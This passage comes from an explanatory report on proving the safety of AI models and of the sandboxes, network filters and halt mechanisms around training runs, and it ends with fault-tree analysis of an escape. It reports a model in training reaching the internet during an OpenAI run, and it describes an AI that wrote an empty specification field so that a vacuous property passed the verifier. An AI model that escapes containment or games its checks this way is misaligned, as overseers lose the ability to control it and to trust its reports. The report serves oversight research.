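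safeNLP is the only entry in the table that involves language, and it does so indirectly. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a tiny network then classifies those numbers, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers generated variants of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing all their numbers. A proof covers every point in that box, but it doesn't cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box or the language model that produced the numbers.

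### Wrong answers and rounding errors

A verifier can use a sound method and still have bugs in its code. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such answers, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner had one, on a benchmark that hides counterexamples to expose unsound tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude write Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 tasks solved and no recorded errors.

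Verifier errors can also go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, far more than the winner's 123, and received full marks, although it had given ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most tasks for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may use a better method, but its score doesn't show whether it does. A developer who submits a verifier's result should expect a reviewer to ask for confirmation from a second, independently written tool.

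A proof that an output stays below a limit may also fail by a tiny amount on the hardware that runs the network. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, whereas chips round after almost every operation, and the result can depend on the order in which they add numbers. One tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but its developers do not claim this for graphics chips.

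The organisers tightened their rules on counterexamples in 2026. A counterexample's input now has to lie exactly inside the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they still award the tool its points but don't penalise a rival that claims a proof. This happened at least once on a benchmark of 50 cruise-control tasks, where α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. Because 34 and 17 add up to 51, the tools must have given opposite answers on at least one task, and none of them lost points.

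An error of 0.0001 rarely matters for a cruise control with a sensible margin, but it matters more when the property being proved has no margin. A developer should therefore prove a slightly stricter limit than the regulator requires, and state the hardware and software on which the network will run.

### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

At each step, a language model assigns a positive probability to every token in its vocabulary, so if the developer samples from those probabilities unchanged, almost any text could appear. A property such as "the model never prints a private address" is then false, but the developer can try to prove how likely a violation is.

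Checking a language model's outputs exactly would mean examining every possible answer, and the number of answers grows exponentially with length. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) keeps the problem manageable by following only the likeliest tokens at each step, for instance until they cover 90% of the probability. This gives exact results for the answers it covers. But if every step keeps 90%, after ten tokens those answers account for only about 35% of the total probability, and a finding of "no biased text" applies only to them.

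BEAVER, which Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, developed at the University of Illinois, keeps account of the part it has not examined. It needs the model, a prompt, and an oracle, which is a program that reads a finished answer and decides whether it satisfies the property. BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers and repeats two steps:

1. It picks the most probable piece of text that it has not yet resolved.
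2. If the text is unfinished, it runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and adds those continuations to the tree. If the text is a finished answer, it asks the oracle for a verdict.

At any moment, the probability of a satisfying answer is at least the total for the answers that passed, and at most 1 minus the total for those that failed. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether the shop opens on Sundays, and the property is that the answer contains no phone number. The search might go like this:

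| Text picked | Probability | Result | Satisfying | Violating | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.00 | "Yes" 0.70, "No" 0.22, "Call" 0.05, many others 0.03 in total | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Yes" | 0.70 | Stops 0.68, continues 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Yes", finished | 0.68 | Passes | 0.68 | 0 | 0.32 |
| "No" | 0.22 | Stops 0.22 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.32 |
| "No", finished | 0.22 | Passes | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
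| "Call" | 0.05 | A phone number 0.03, "us" 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| "Call" and the number | 0.03 | Stops 0.03 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The same, finished | 0.03 | Fails | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The probability that the answer contains no phone number is now between 0.90 and 0.97. The user can stop here or continue to narrow the range, and the bounds are valid either way.

The user normally sets a tolerance, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved text has a probability above it. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one text per run of the model can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs. A text cannot be more probable than its beginning, so every method has to extend all the unfinished texts above the tolerance. BEAVER extends only those. To save memory, it discards very unlikely tokens but counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds stay sound.

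### What BEAVER established about five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with between 4 and 70 billion weights: two from the Qwen3 family, and one each from Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. For each of three tasks they gave every model the same 300 prompts, combining an ordinary request with instructions that pushed the model to misbehave. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a satisfying answer was below 0.9, and safe otherwise. Added up over the five models, the verdicts were as follows:

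| Task | What the oracle rejects | Longest answer | Proved risky | Proved safe | Undecided | Average runs of the model per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron emails | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
| Insecure code | Code that matches one of 64 patterns | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| Toxic text | Text that a classifier scores at 0.5 or more | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

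These proofs cover models far larger than any in the competition, and the results vary widely between models. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 279 of the 300 prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B but only 54 for Qwen3-4B. It took about two minutes per prompt on the two harder tasks, but it can work on many prompts at once, so it finished all 300 for a task in under 25 minutes on one or two graphics chips. That is fast enough for a developer to repeat at every checkpoint, which would be necessary because a proof about one set of weights doesn't apply to the next.

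Wadhwa and colleagues also compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws random answers. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the computation. The comparison somewhat favors BEAVER, because the other verifier also had to avoid any chance of error, so it could count only the exact probability of each distinct answer it had drawn. An ordinary statistical estimate from the same samples would probably have identified many of the risky prompts, with a small chance of being wrong.

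BEAVER's "safe" verdict is weak because it allows a violation in as many as one answer in ten, and tightening it takes many more runs. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance for Qwen3-4B on insecure code from 0.01 to 0.0001, the average gap between the two bounds shrank from 0.39 to 0.15, but the average number of runs per prompt rose from 219 to 6,126. If that pace continued, reaching a gap of one in a million would take about 25 more tenfold cuts in the tolerance, each requiring roughly five times as many runs as the one before. BEAVER is therefore much more useful for proving that a checkpoint is unfit than for proving that a catastrophic answer is extremely rare.

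### One prompt, one oracle

BEAVER's bounds apply to one exact prompt. Changing a word can change every probability in the tree, and there are far too many possible prompts to verify one by one. Wadhwa and colleagues partly address this by drawing prompts at random from a defined collection. From their 300 privacy prompts, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the collection are risky for each of the five models. This combines a proof about each sampled prompt with a statistical inference about the rest. The inference holds for users who pick prompts the way the experimenters did, but it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst prompt.

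The bounds also depend on the oracle's accuracy. A model would pass the privacy test even if it printed a real private address, as long as that address was missing from the Enron list. Because "harmful" has no complete specification, every oracle will miss some harmful text or reject some harmless text. A reviewer should examine the oracle as closely as any other specification, for example by comparing its classifications with those of human experts.

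Long outputs are another problem. An agent in a reinforcement learning run may write thousands of tokens and receive replies from its tools, which BEAVER would also have to model. Reasoning models are a problem even when the final answer is short, because they first write a long chain of thought. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two such models by sampling 50 chains for each prompt and bounding only the answer that followed each chain. For one model, 9 of the 10 coding prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so a bound on the answer after one chain reveals little about the prompt as a whole.

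The bounds assume that the developer samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, so a different sampling setting requires a new proof. The proof that the bounds are sound also treats those probabilities as exact, though rounding can change them slightly. Wadhwa and colleagues found that repeating an analysis with larger limits on computation moved at most two prompts per category, which they attribute partly to small variations in the model's probabilities from run to run.

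### Proving only that a model can misbehave

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute only a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. They search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up the probabilities of those they find. The true probability must be at least that total. To find harmful answers quickly, they compare the model's internal activity on sample harmful and harmless answers, and use the difference to decide which branches to explore. Errors in this guidance don't invalidate the bound, because they count an answer only after the oracle has rejected it, and they take the answer's probability directly from the model.

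The method suits rare harms. Nazeri and colleagues asked the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 for the best ways to rob a bank. Random sampling produced no harmful answer in about 1,000 generated tokens, so at one setting it could show only, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a harmful answer was at most 10%. With about the same number of tokens, the guided search proved that the probability was at least 1.3 in a million. The other models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, are also small by current standards.

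A lower limit on the probability of harm cannot show that a model is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and gave it the same computing budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity, it proved 20 prompts risky for Gemma-3-12B, compared with BEAVER's 47, and proved none safe. But that test used the 10% threshold, so it did not measure what the method does best. A regulator could use the method to reject a developer's claim. If the developer says that a harmful answer has a probability below one in a billion, finding a few harmful answers with a total probability of one in a million refutes the claim.

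### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

BEAVER and the guided search learn about a model by running it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues instead asked whether understanding how a network computes its answers, the goal of interpretability research, could shorten a proof.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. The simplest way to prove how often such a network is right is to run it on every input. With four numbers, each taking one of 64 values, there are about 16.8 million inputs, which is feasible, but each extra number multiplies the count by 64. Explaining how the network works can replace much of this testing. For instance, if one part of the network gives more attention to larger numbers, a proof can bound the effect that smaller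 numbers could have on the result, and so cover a large group of inputs at once.

The team tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network and usually gave looser bounds. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that no explanation accounted for. Each had little effect alone, but a proof has to allow for all of them shifting the result in the same direction, and these allowances add up.

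These networks have a single layer and do one simple task, and the property proved was accuracy averaged over all inputs, which can be high even if a network makes a rare but disastrous mistake. A safety proof of this kind for a large model would need an explanation of nearly everything in the model that could affect the property. Interpretability researchers are a long way from such an explanation, and even with a good partial one, the proof would still have to bound the effect of whatever remained unexplained.

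## Proving the software and hardware around the model

The sandbox, the network filter and the halt mechanism exist before a training run starts, and engineers can read their code. A developer can therefore try to prove that they will work whatever weights the run produces. These proofs are the closest to being ready of any that a regulator might demand before a run. They assume the model is an unknown program that may attempt anything, so they don't require a forecast of its abilities.

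The properties worth proving are mostly easy to state, but each proof relies on something that engineers have to check in another way:

| Part | Property to prove | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Programs inside cannot read or change memory outside | The chip enforces its own protection rules |
| Network filter | No message from the cluster reaches an outside address | Every route out passes through the filter |
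| Access to weights | No program reads the weights without a valid credential | Nobody can forge or steal a credential |
| Halt mechanism | The model produces no output after a fixed delay | Someone, or some monitor, gives the order to stop |
| Logs | No program can alter a record once it is written | The storage device really is write-once |

### seL4, a proved kernel

A sandbox is only as strong as the kernel beneath it, the core of the operating system that decides which program may use which memory and devices. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel with only the functions that need full control of the machine. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that developed it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and has verified 7,500 of the lines of C. People wrote the 200,000-line proof by hand, and a computer checked it. The project, including design, documentation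 and a good deal of new research, took about 25 person-years.

The main theorem is that the C code does exactly what an abstract specification describes. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards list some consequences in *The HACMS program* (2017). The kernel has no buffer overflows (the array error from the opening example) and never uses memory it has already freed. It also guarantees integrity and confidentiality, so one program can't change or read another's data without permission.

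seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out where faults could remain. The proof assumes that the assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware are all correct. It no longer has to assume this of the compiler on some types of chip, because an automatic tool verifies the compiler's output.

The assumption about direct memory access probably matters most for AI training. Some devices read and write memory without going through the processor, and the proof assumes that they are absent or behave properly. A training cluster contains many such devices, including graphics chips and network cards. For the proof to apply there, someone would also have to verify the software that controls them.

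The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, which leak information through how long an operation takes. Work on these continues and depends on a new "contract" specifying the hardware behavior that software can rely on, according to Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. Sison also describes a long-standing gap between proofs about the kernel and proofs about the programs that run on it. A developer who ran a proved filter on a proved kernel would therefore not automatically have a single proof covering both.

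Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. One late addition to seL4 affected less than 5% of the code, but verifying the software again took about a person-year. An AI company may change its research cluster every day. Before AI could help with verification, Trustworthy Systems estimated that verified software cost roughly $200–400 per line. At that rate, a million lines of containment code would have cost $200–400 million.

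### The quadcopter that the red team could not hack

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the HACMS programme to find out whether verified software would stop real attackers. DARPA first gave professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles and their documentation and source code. The hackers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. For example, they could take over a small quadcopter in flight and shut out its operator.

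Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what the programme called high-assurance code. They proved that the software was memory-safe, that it dropped every malformed message and every message from an unauthenticated sender, and that every valid message would eventually reach the motor controller. After 16 months they gave the quadcopter back to the red team, who again had six weeks and all the source code but this time could not break in.

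This is stronger evidence than most failed searches for flaws, because the same amount of time had been enough to break into every vehicle at the start. Tests of CompCert, a verified compiler, gave similar evidence. The seL4 project quotes testers who spent about six years of processor time on CompCert without finding a program it translated wrongly. They had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

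HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks that required physical access to the vehicle. The quadcopter was also easier to secure than a training sandbox, because it could ignore everything except a small set of messages from its operator, whereas a sandbox has to run whatever code the model writes.

### A theorem about every action a model could take

The agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions, decides which tools an AI agent may call. A kernel keeps programs apart but doesn't make that decision. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that one framework, PocketFlow, enforces a policy on every action the model could request. They describe the proof as the first of its kind.

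They treat the framework as a machine that moves between states. In state s, the model requests an action a. The framework responds with an event e, such as opening a file, and moves to state s′. If it refuses the request, e is an event with no effect. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true when the step is allowed. The theorem says that

for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i.

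To prove it, one first writes a simplified version of the framework and shows that it obeys the policy under every sequence of actions. One then shows that the detailed version never departs from the simplified one. Three facts are enough for this:

1. The two versions start in matching states.
2. Whenever the detailed version takes a step, the simplified one can take a matching step in response to the same action, and they end in matching states again.
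3. If the simplified version's step obeys the policy, so does the detailed version's.

By induction, the detailed version always obeys the policy. In the proof, the model is only a source of actions, and the verifier allows for any action. The proof therefore covers any sequence of actions, however cleverly a more capable model might choose them.

PocketFlow accepts four types of action. Its policy lets the agent read files only inside a set workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Moon and Varshney had Anthropic's Claude models write the specifications and proofs for two example agents. Checking each path through the framework took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

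The theorem's main assumption, called effect exclusivity, is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework. The theorem does not cover faults in the operating system, the hardware or the Python software that runs the framework, so the paper recommends putting an ordinary sandbox underneath. It also does not cover the content of what a model writes, such as whether it is true or manipulative.

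The guarantee also depends on how narrow the list of approved actions is. If an approved tool can run any command, the theorem shows only that the framework called an approved tool, and the kernel and network filter have to restrict what the command does. This is a serious limit for reinforcement learning, where models have to run a wide range of ordinary software. Such a proof would be more useful at the few points where an action affects something outside the sandbox, such as starting another job or sending data to another machine.

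### How AI has cheapened proof

AI has greatly reduced the human effort needed for proofs about software. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, in 102 days with the help of AI agents. If both worked on it throughout, that is a little over half a person-year. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 27 for seL4. They did not inspect the proofs, but they designed the overall approach, were heavily involved in the specifications, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as the paper.

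The comparison with seL4 is only rough, because the 25 person-years also included designing a kernel and inventing tools. The new proof goes further in some respects, covering the start-up code, the assembly code, several processor cores working at once and a disk controller with direct access to memory, and it applies to the exact bytes of the finished kernel. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official processor description that the proof relied on.

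A theorem about xv6's sandbox comes quite close to what a training run needs. It guarantees that the kernel stays safe whatever an unverified program in the sandbox does, and that the program can't modify any files except those it was explicitly given. But it doesn't show that one program cannot observe another's data, which seL4's confidentiality proof does show, except for leaks through timing. The xv6 theorem also concerns a machine with eight cores, and nobody has published a similar proof for a cluster of thousands of graphics chips.

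AI systems can also take over much of the routine work on existing proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes one that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. People had already stated the theorems, and the effort needed for that part of the work has fallen the least.

### What people still have to read

People have not agreed on what "contained" means for a training cluster, so a reviewer has to find out what the developer's theorem states. A post on a cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that Lean proofs are "highly sensitive" to how the theorem is formulated, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts.

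In one example, Moon and Varshney gave the AI a template with fields for recording sensitive actions, but the fields didn't match what one of the two agents did. When the AI could see the agent's code, it left the relevant field empty. The resulting property in effect required only that every item on an empty list be allowed, which is true of any system. It therefore passed the verifier and three extra tests meant to catch worthless specifications, while the agent's real actions went unchecked. When the AI could not see the code, it adapted the field to stand for the agent's actions, and the property kept some content.

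A theorem can also be weaker than it sounds. The xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a computer that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out and note that running the system shows that it does produce output. A reviewer could similarly test a containment proof by removing a safeguard and confirming that the proof then fails.

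Making proofs easier to produce therefore changes the kind of work reviewers do more than the amount. Someone still has to read the specification and the assumptions, and confirm that the developer is running the software the proof covers. If AI also wrote the specification, it needs at least as much scrutiny, because nothing checks it automatically.

### ARIA's change of plan

The most ambitious public programme in this field has changed direction because of faster AI progress. The British agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the paper on Guaranteed Safe AI. ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as power grids. The AI would act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks the AI's proposals against a specification. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade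 countries to allow powerful AI to be deployed only in this way.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. The agency put more effort into general tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections such as those between parts of a water system.

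A new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. In it, programme director Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient instead. The £18 million meant for specialised AI has gone to the tools. The first applications are in cybersecurity. The precedent is HACMS, which included tests on a helicopter that can carry a crew. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs grow, and is funding ways to help people audit them.

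This is a setback for anyone who hoped that governments would soon make gatekeepers compulsory. But Ammann's reason is political, and the thesis does not conclude that gatekeepers cannot work. The tools would also suit a developer verifying a firewall around a training cluster, a much smaller task than verifying an AI system's effects on a power grid.

### OpenAI's containment in autumn 2026

OpenAI's containment failed in September even though the company had already strengthened it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August. The company isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened the network rules and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when not in use. On September 20, a model in training gained limited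 internet access from an environment that was supposed to be offline.

OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, according to the company's statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

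Proving the network filter's code correct might not have prevented this. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* attributes the failure to a configuration error, and a correct program with the wrong settings can still let traffic through. A useful proof would also have to cover the settings, and the developer would have to repeat it whenever someone changed them.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training resumed on October 1 without live internet access. Models that need to practise browsing now use a stored collection of web pages. OpenAI describes three layers of containment: sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test these layers.

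Cutting the connections was probably better than trying to secure each one. After the July breach, OpenAI had kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication, and its testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard. A proof of containment would also have had to cover each connection as an exception, so having fewer connections reduces what must be proved or assumed.

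OpenAI's new halt mechanism, Control Room, looks like a good candidate for verification. Before a model generates output for a research job, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room is unavailable, the engine treats the job as not having permission. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that output ends at most 35 seconds after an order to stop. OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs, while the engine has a small number of uniform paths. That would also make a proof shorter and easier to keep up to date. But the 35 seconds begin when the order arrives, so even a perfect proof would not rule out a delay like September's, when the order came hours late.

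OpenAI also wants developers to log agents' actions to write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would preserve evidence after an incident but would not prevent one.

### A valid proof with a false assumption

Proofs about who may read a model's weights or halt a run usually depend on cryptography. The HACMS researchers proved that their quadcopter ignores unauthenticated messages, but this keeps attackers out only if they cannot forge a credential. A signed halt command depends on the same assumption, which rests on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard but generally have not proved to be.

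On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods now in use on the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. If a developer had relied on one of the affected methods to prove that only authorised staff could copy a model's weights, every step of the proof would still be correct and a checker would still accept it, but the protection it described would have been missing from the start. In the notation used earlier for Guaranteed Safe AI, this possibility belongs in η, the probability that reality lies outside the models the proof covers.

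The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics, and they plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They have not named the affected algorithms, so other developers can't yet tell which of their own proofs the findings undermine.

Newer cryptography can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, although it affected no production systems. A developer should therefore list every cryptographic method that a containment proof relies on, with a plan for replacing each one. Some safeguards need no cryptography, such as letting an operator stop the run by cutting the cluster's power by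 hand.

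## Building a fault tree for a training run

The false assumptions that can undo a valid proof belong in a fault tree, next to software bugs, wrong settings and slow reactions.

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault-tree analysis in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early calculation for Apollo gave such a low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back that NASA avoided quantified risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the nuclear industry, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied fault trees to whole power plants. A review group then urged the US regulator to use them more widely, and the regulator published its own *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981.

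### Fixing the top event

Five of the eight steps in NASA's procedure come before anyone draws a tree. The analyst settles the purpose of the analysis, the top event, the scope, the level of detail and ground rules, such as how to name events. The analyst then constructs the tree, evaluates it and interprets the results.

Stamatelatos and colleagues report that a surprising number of analysts define the top event wrongly because they never check it with the decision-maker. For a training run, the decision-maker may be a regulator, in which case the developer should agree on the wording with the regulator before building the tree.

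They advise defining success before failure, and stating both what goes wrong and when. Suppose a developer writes "the model acts on outside systems and is not stopped". When a model got online during a run in September 2026, OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to stop the run, but they did stop it, so the incident might not count under this wording. Adding a deadline removes the doubt: "At any time during reinforcement learning, the model sends a command to a computer outside the cluster, and its output continues for more than ten minutes afterwards."

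The scope determines which causes the tree covers. The *Fault Tree Handbook* uses the example of a telephone. If the bell is too quiet, the analyst can treat the telephone alone as the system, but if there is static on the line, the system has to include the wires outside. For a training run, the developer has to decide whether to include the cloud provider, the contractors who maintain the network and the staff on call at night. Anything left out should still appear on the tree with its assumed state, so that a reviewer can see, for example, that the developer has assumed the cloud provider makes no mistakes.

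A fault tree also describes only one configuration. A model that has no tools during pretraining and many during reinforcement learning needs a separate tree for each stage. If the analysis leads engineers to change the design, they need to analyze the new design too.

### Working back through the causes

NASA advises analysts to "think small" when drawing the tree, working backwards from the failure one step at a time. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. The analyst then looks for immediate causes in the pipe behind the tap, rather than jumping straight to a burst main in the street.

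In a training run, an analyst might ask why the model's output continued after an escape. Either the inference engine received no halt order, or it received one and did not stop. If it received none, either nobody sent an order or the order got lost. If nobody sent one, either monitoring did not detect the escape or someone saw the alert and did not act. An analyst who wrote "monitoring failed" straight away would have missed the other explanations.

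The gates depend on how the parts connect. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate this with a pipe that runs from a source through two valves to a receiver. No water arrives if the source is dry, the first valve is shut or the second valve is shut, so an OR gate joins the causes. If the problem is unwanted water at the receiver, the source must be supplying it and both valves must be letting it through, so an AND gate joins the causes.

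A training run can fail because a halt order is lost or because a command from an escaping model gets out. A break anywhere between the alert and the inference engine is enough to lose the halt order. If the barriers against the model's command stand one behind another, the command has to get past all of them, so the fault tree joins their failures with an AND gate. If each barrier guards a different exit, a hole in any one of them is enough, so the tree uses an OR gate.

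The analyst should also look for faults in which no component is broken. If a drawbridge rises because its operator gave the command at the wrong moment, the bridge has worked correctly, but the event still belongs in the tree. The same is true when a network filter correctly enforces a mistaken rule.

The analyst can stop expanding the tree at the level where the best failure data exist, but has to go deeper if two events might share a cause. An analyst can divide a pump into a motor, a seal and a switch, each with a known failure rate, but nobody can divide a neural network this way, so "the model attempts to act on an outside system" has to remain a basic event.

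### A worked example with invented numbers

The following tree has five basic events. All the probabilities are invented, and each applies to one whole training run.

| Event | Meaning | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model attempts to act on an outside system | 0.1 |
| B1 | A flaw in the sandbox software lets the attempt through | 0.001 |
| B2 | A misconfigured network rule lets the attempt through | 0.01 |
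| C | Monitoring misses the attempt | 0.05 |
| D | The halt order fails | 0.01 |

The top event is that the model acts on outside systems during the run and is not stopped in time. It requires an attempt, a hole in the containment and a failure to stop the run:

Top event = A AND (B1 OR B2) AND (C OR D).

A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. For example, A, B1, B2 and C together cause the top event, but the set is not minimal because either B1 or B2 could be left out. To find the minimal cut sets, one multiplies out the brackets as in ordinary algebra, taking one event from each:

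| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1, C | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 | 0.000005 | 8% |
| A, B1, D | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.000001 | 2% |
| A, B2, C | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.00005 | 76% |
| A, B2, D | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 | 15% |

The probabilities add up to 0.000066. This is slightly too high, because two cut sets can occur in the same run and the sum counts that run twice. For an exact answer, one can work up through the gates. If X and Y are independent,

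P(X AND Y) = P(X) × P(Y)

P(X OR Y) = 1 − (1 − P(X)) × (1 − P(Y)).

The probability of a hole in the containment is therefore 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.01099, and the probability of a failure to stop the run is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.0595. Multiplying these by 0.1 gives 0.0000654, or about 6.5 in 100,000 per run. The simple sum is only about 1% higher and is usually close enough when probabilities are small. If the same event appears in several places in a tree, calculating gate by gate can give the wrong answer, so analysts work from the cut sets or use software.

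Even without the numbers, the cut sets show that one or two failures alone can't cause the accident, because each set has three events. When the numbers are included, about three-quarters of the risk comes from one combination, in which the model makes an attempt, a network rule is wrong, and monitoring misses the attempt.

The result also depends heavily on the gates. B1 and B2 are joined by an OR gate, so either fault alone gives the model a way out. A developer might argue that the network filter stands behind the sandbox, so both have to fail. Using an AND gate there, with the same probabilities, lowers the result by a factor of 1,100, to about 6 in 100 million. No plausible correction to a single probability would change it as much. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence for each AND gate, such as a network diagram showing that no route avoids the second barrier.

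### What a perfect proof would change

If the developer proves the sandbox software correct, and every assumption behind the proof holds, the probability of B1 falls to zero. This lowers the risk from about 6.5 to 5.95 in 100,000, or by only 9%, even though the proof is one of the hardest tasks in the submission. In this example, eliminating mistakes in the network rules would cut the risk by 91%.

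The benefit of the proof also depends on which improvements come first. If better checks had already reduced B2 to 0.0001, the proof would remove 91% of the remaining risk. A developer can use the tree to decide what to prove first and repeat the calculation after each improvement.

Stamatelatos and colleagues also describe the success tree, which reverses the same logic to show what would guarantee that the accident cannot happen. Any one of three conditions would guarantee it in this example: the model never makes an attempt, neither B1 nor B2 occurs, or neither C nor D occurs. A proof about the sandbox establishes only part of the second condition. The developer would also have to prove the network rules correct and show that the model has no other way out.

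### When one cause defeats several safeguards

The calculation so far treats the five events as independent. If they are not, the rule for an AND gate becomes

P(X AND Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X).

Suppose that whatever causes containment to fail often also keeps the monitor from detecting the failure. For example, an engineer's mistaken change to the settings might connect a sandbox to the internet and stop its logs from reaching the monitor. If C is 0.5 instead of 0.05 once containment has failed, the probability of failing to stop the run is 1 − 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.505, and the risk of the top event rises by a factor of about 8.5, to 5.5 in 10,000.

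Ordinary tests of the monitor would probably not reveal this. Containment holds in about 99% of runs, and in those runs the monitor still misses only 5% of attempts. Its average miss rate over all runs rises from 5% to about 5.5%, which is easy to mistake for chance. To find the problem, the developer would have to test the monitor with the containment deliberately broken.

This is a common-cause failure, like the power cut that could silence both alarms in the earlier example. One of NASA's examples is a set of check valves that someone installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards. Stamatelatos and colleagues show how large the effect can be with three identical components, each of which fails with probability p = 0.001. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability p³, or one in a billion. Now suppose that a fraction β of each component's failures, here 1%, comes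 from a cause that disables all three. The probability becomes roughly

p³ + βp = 0.000000001 + 0.00001,

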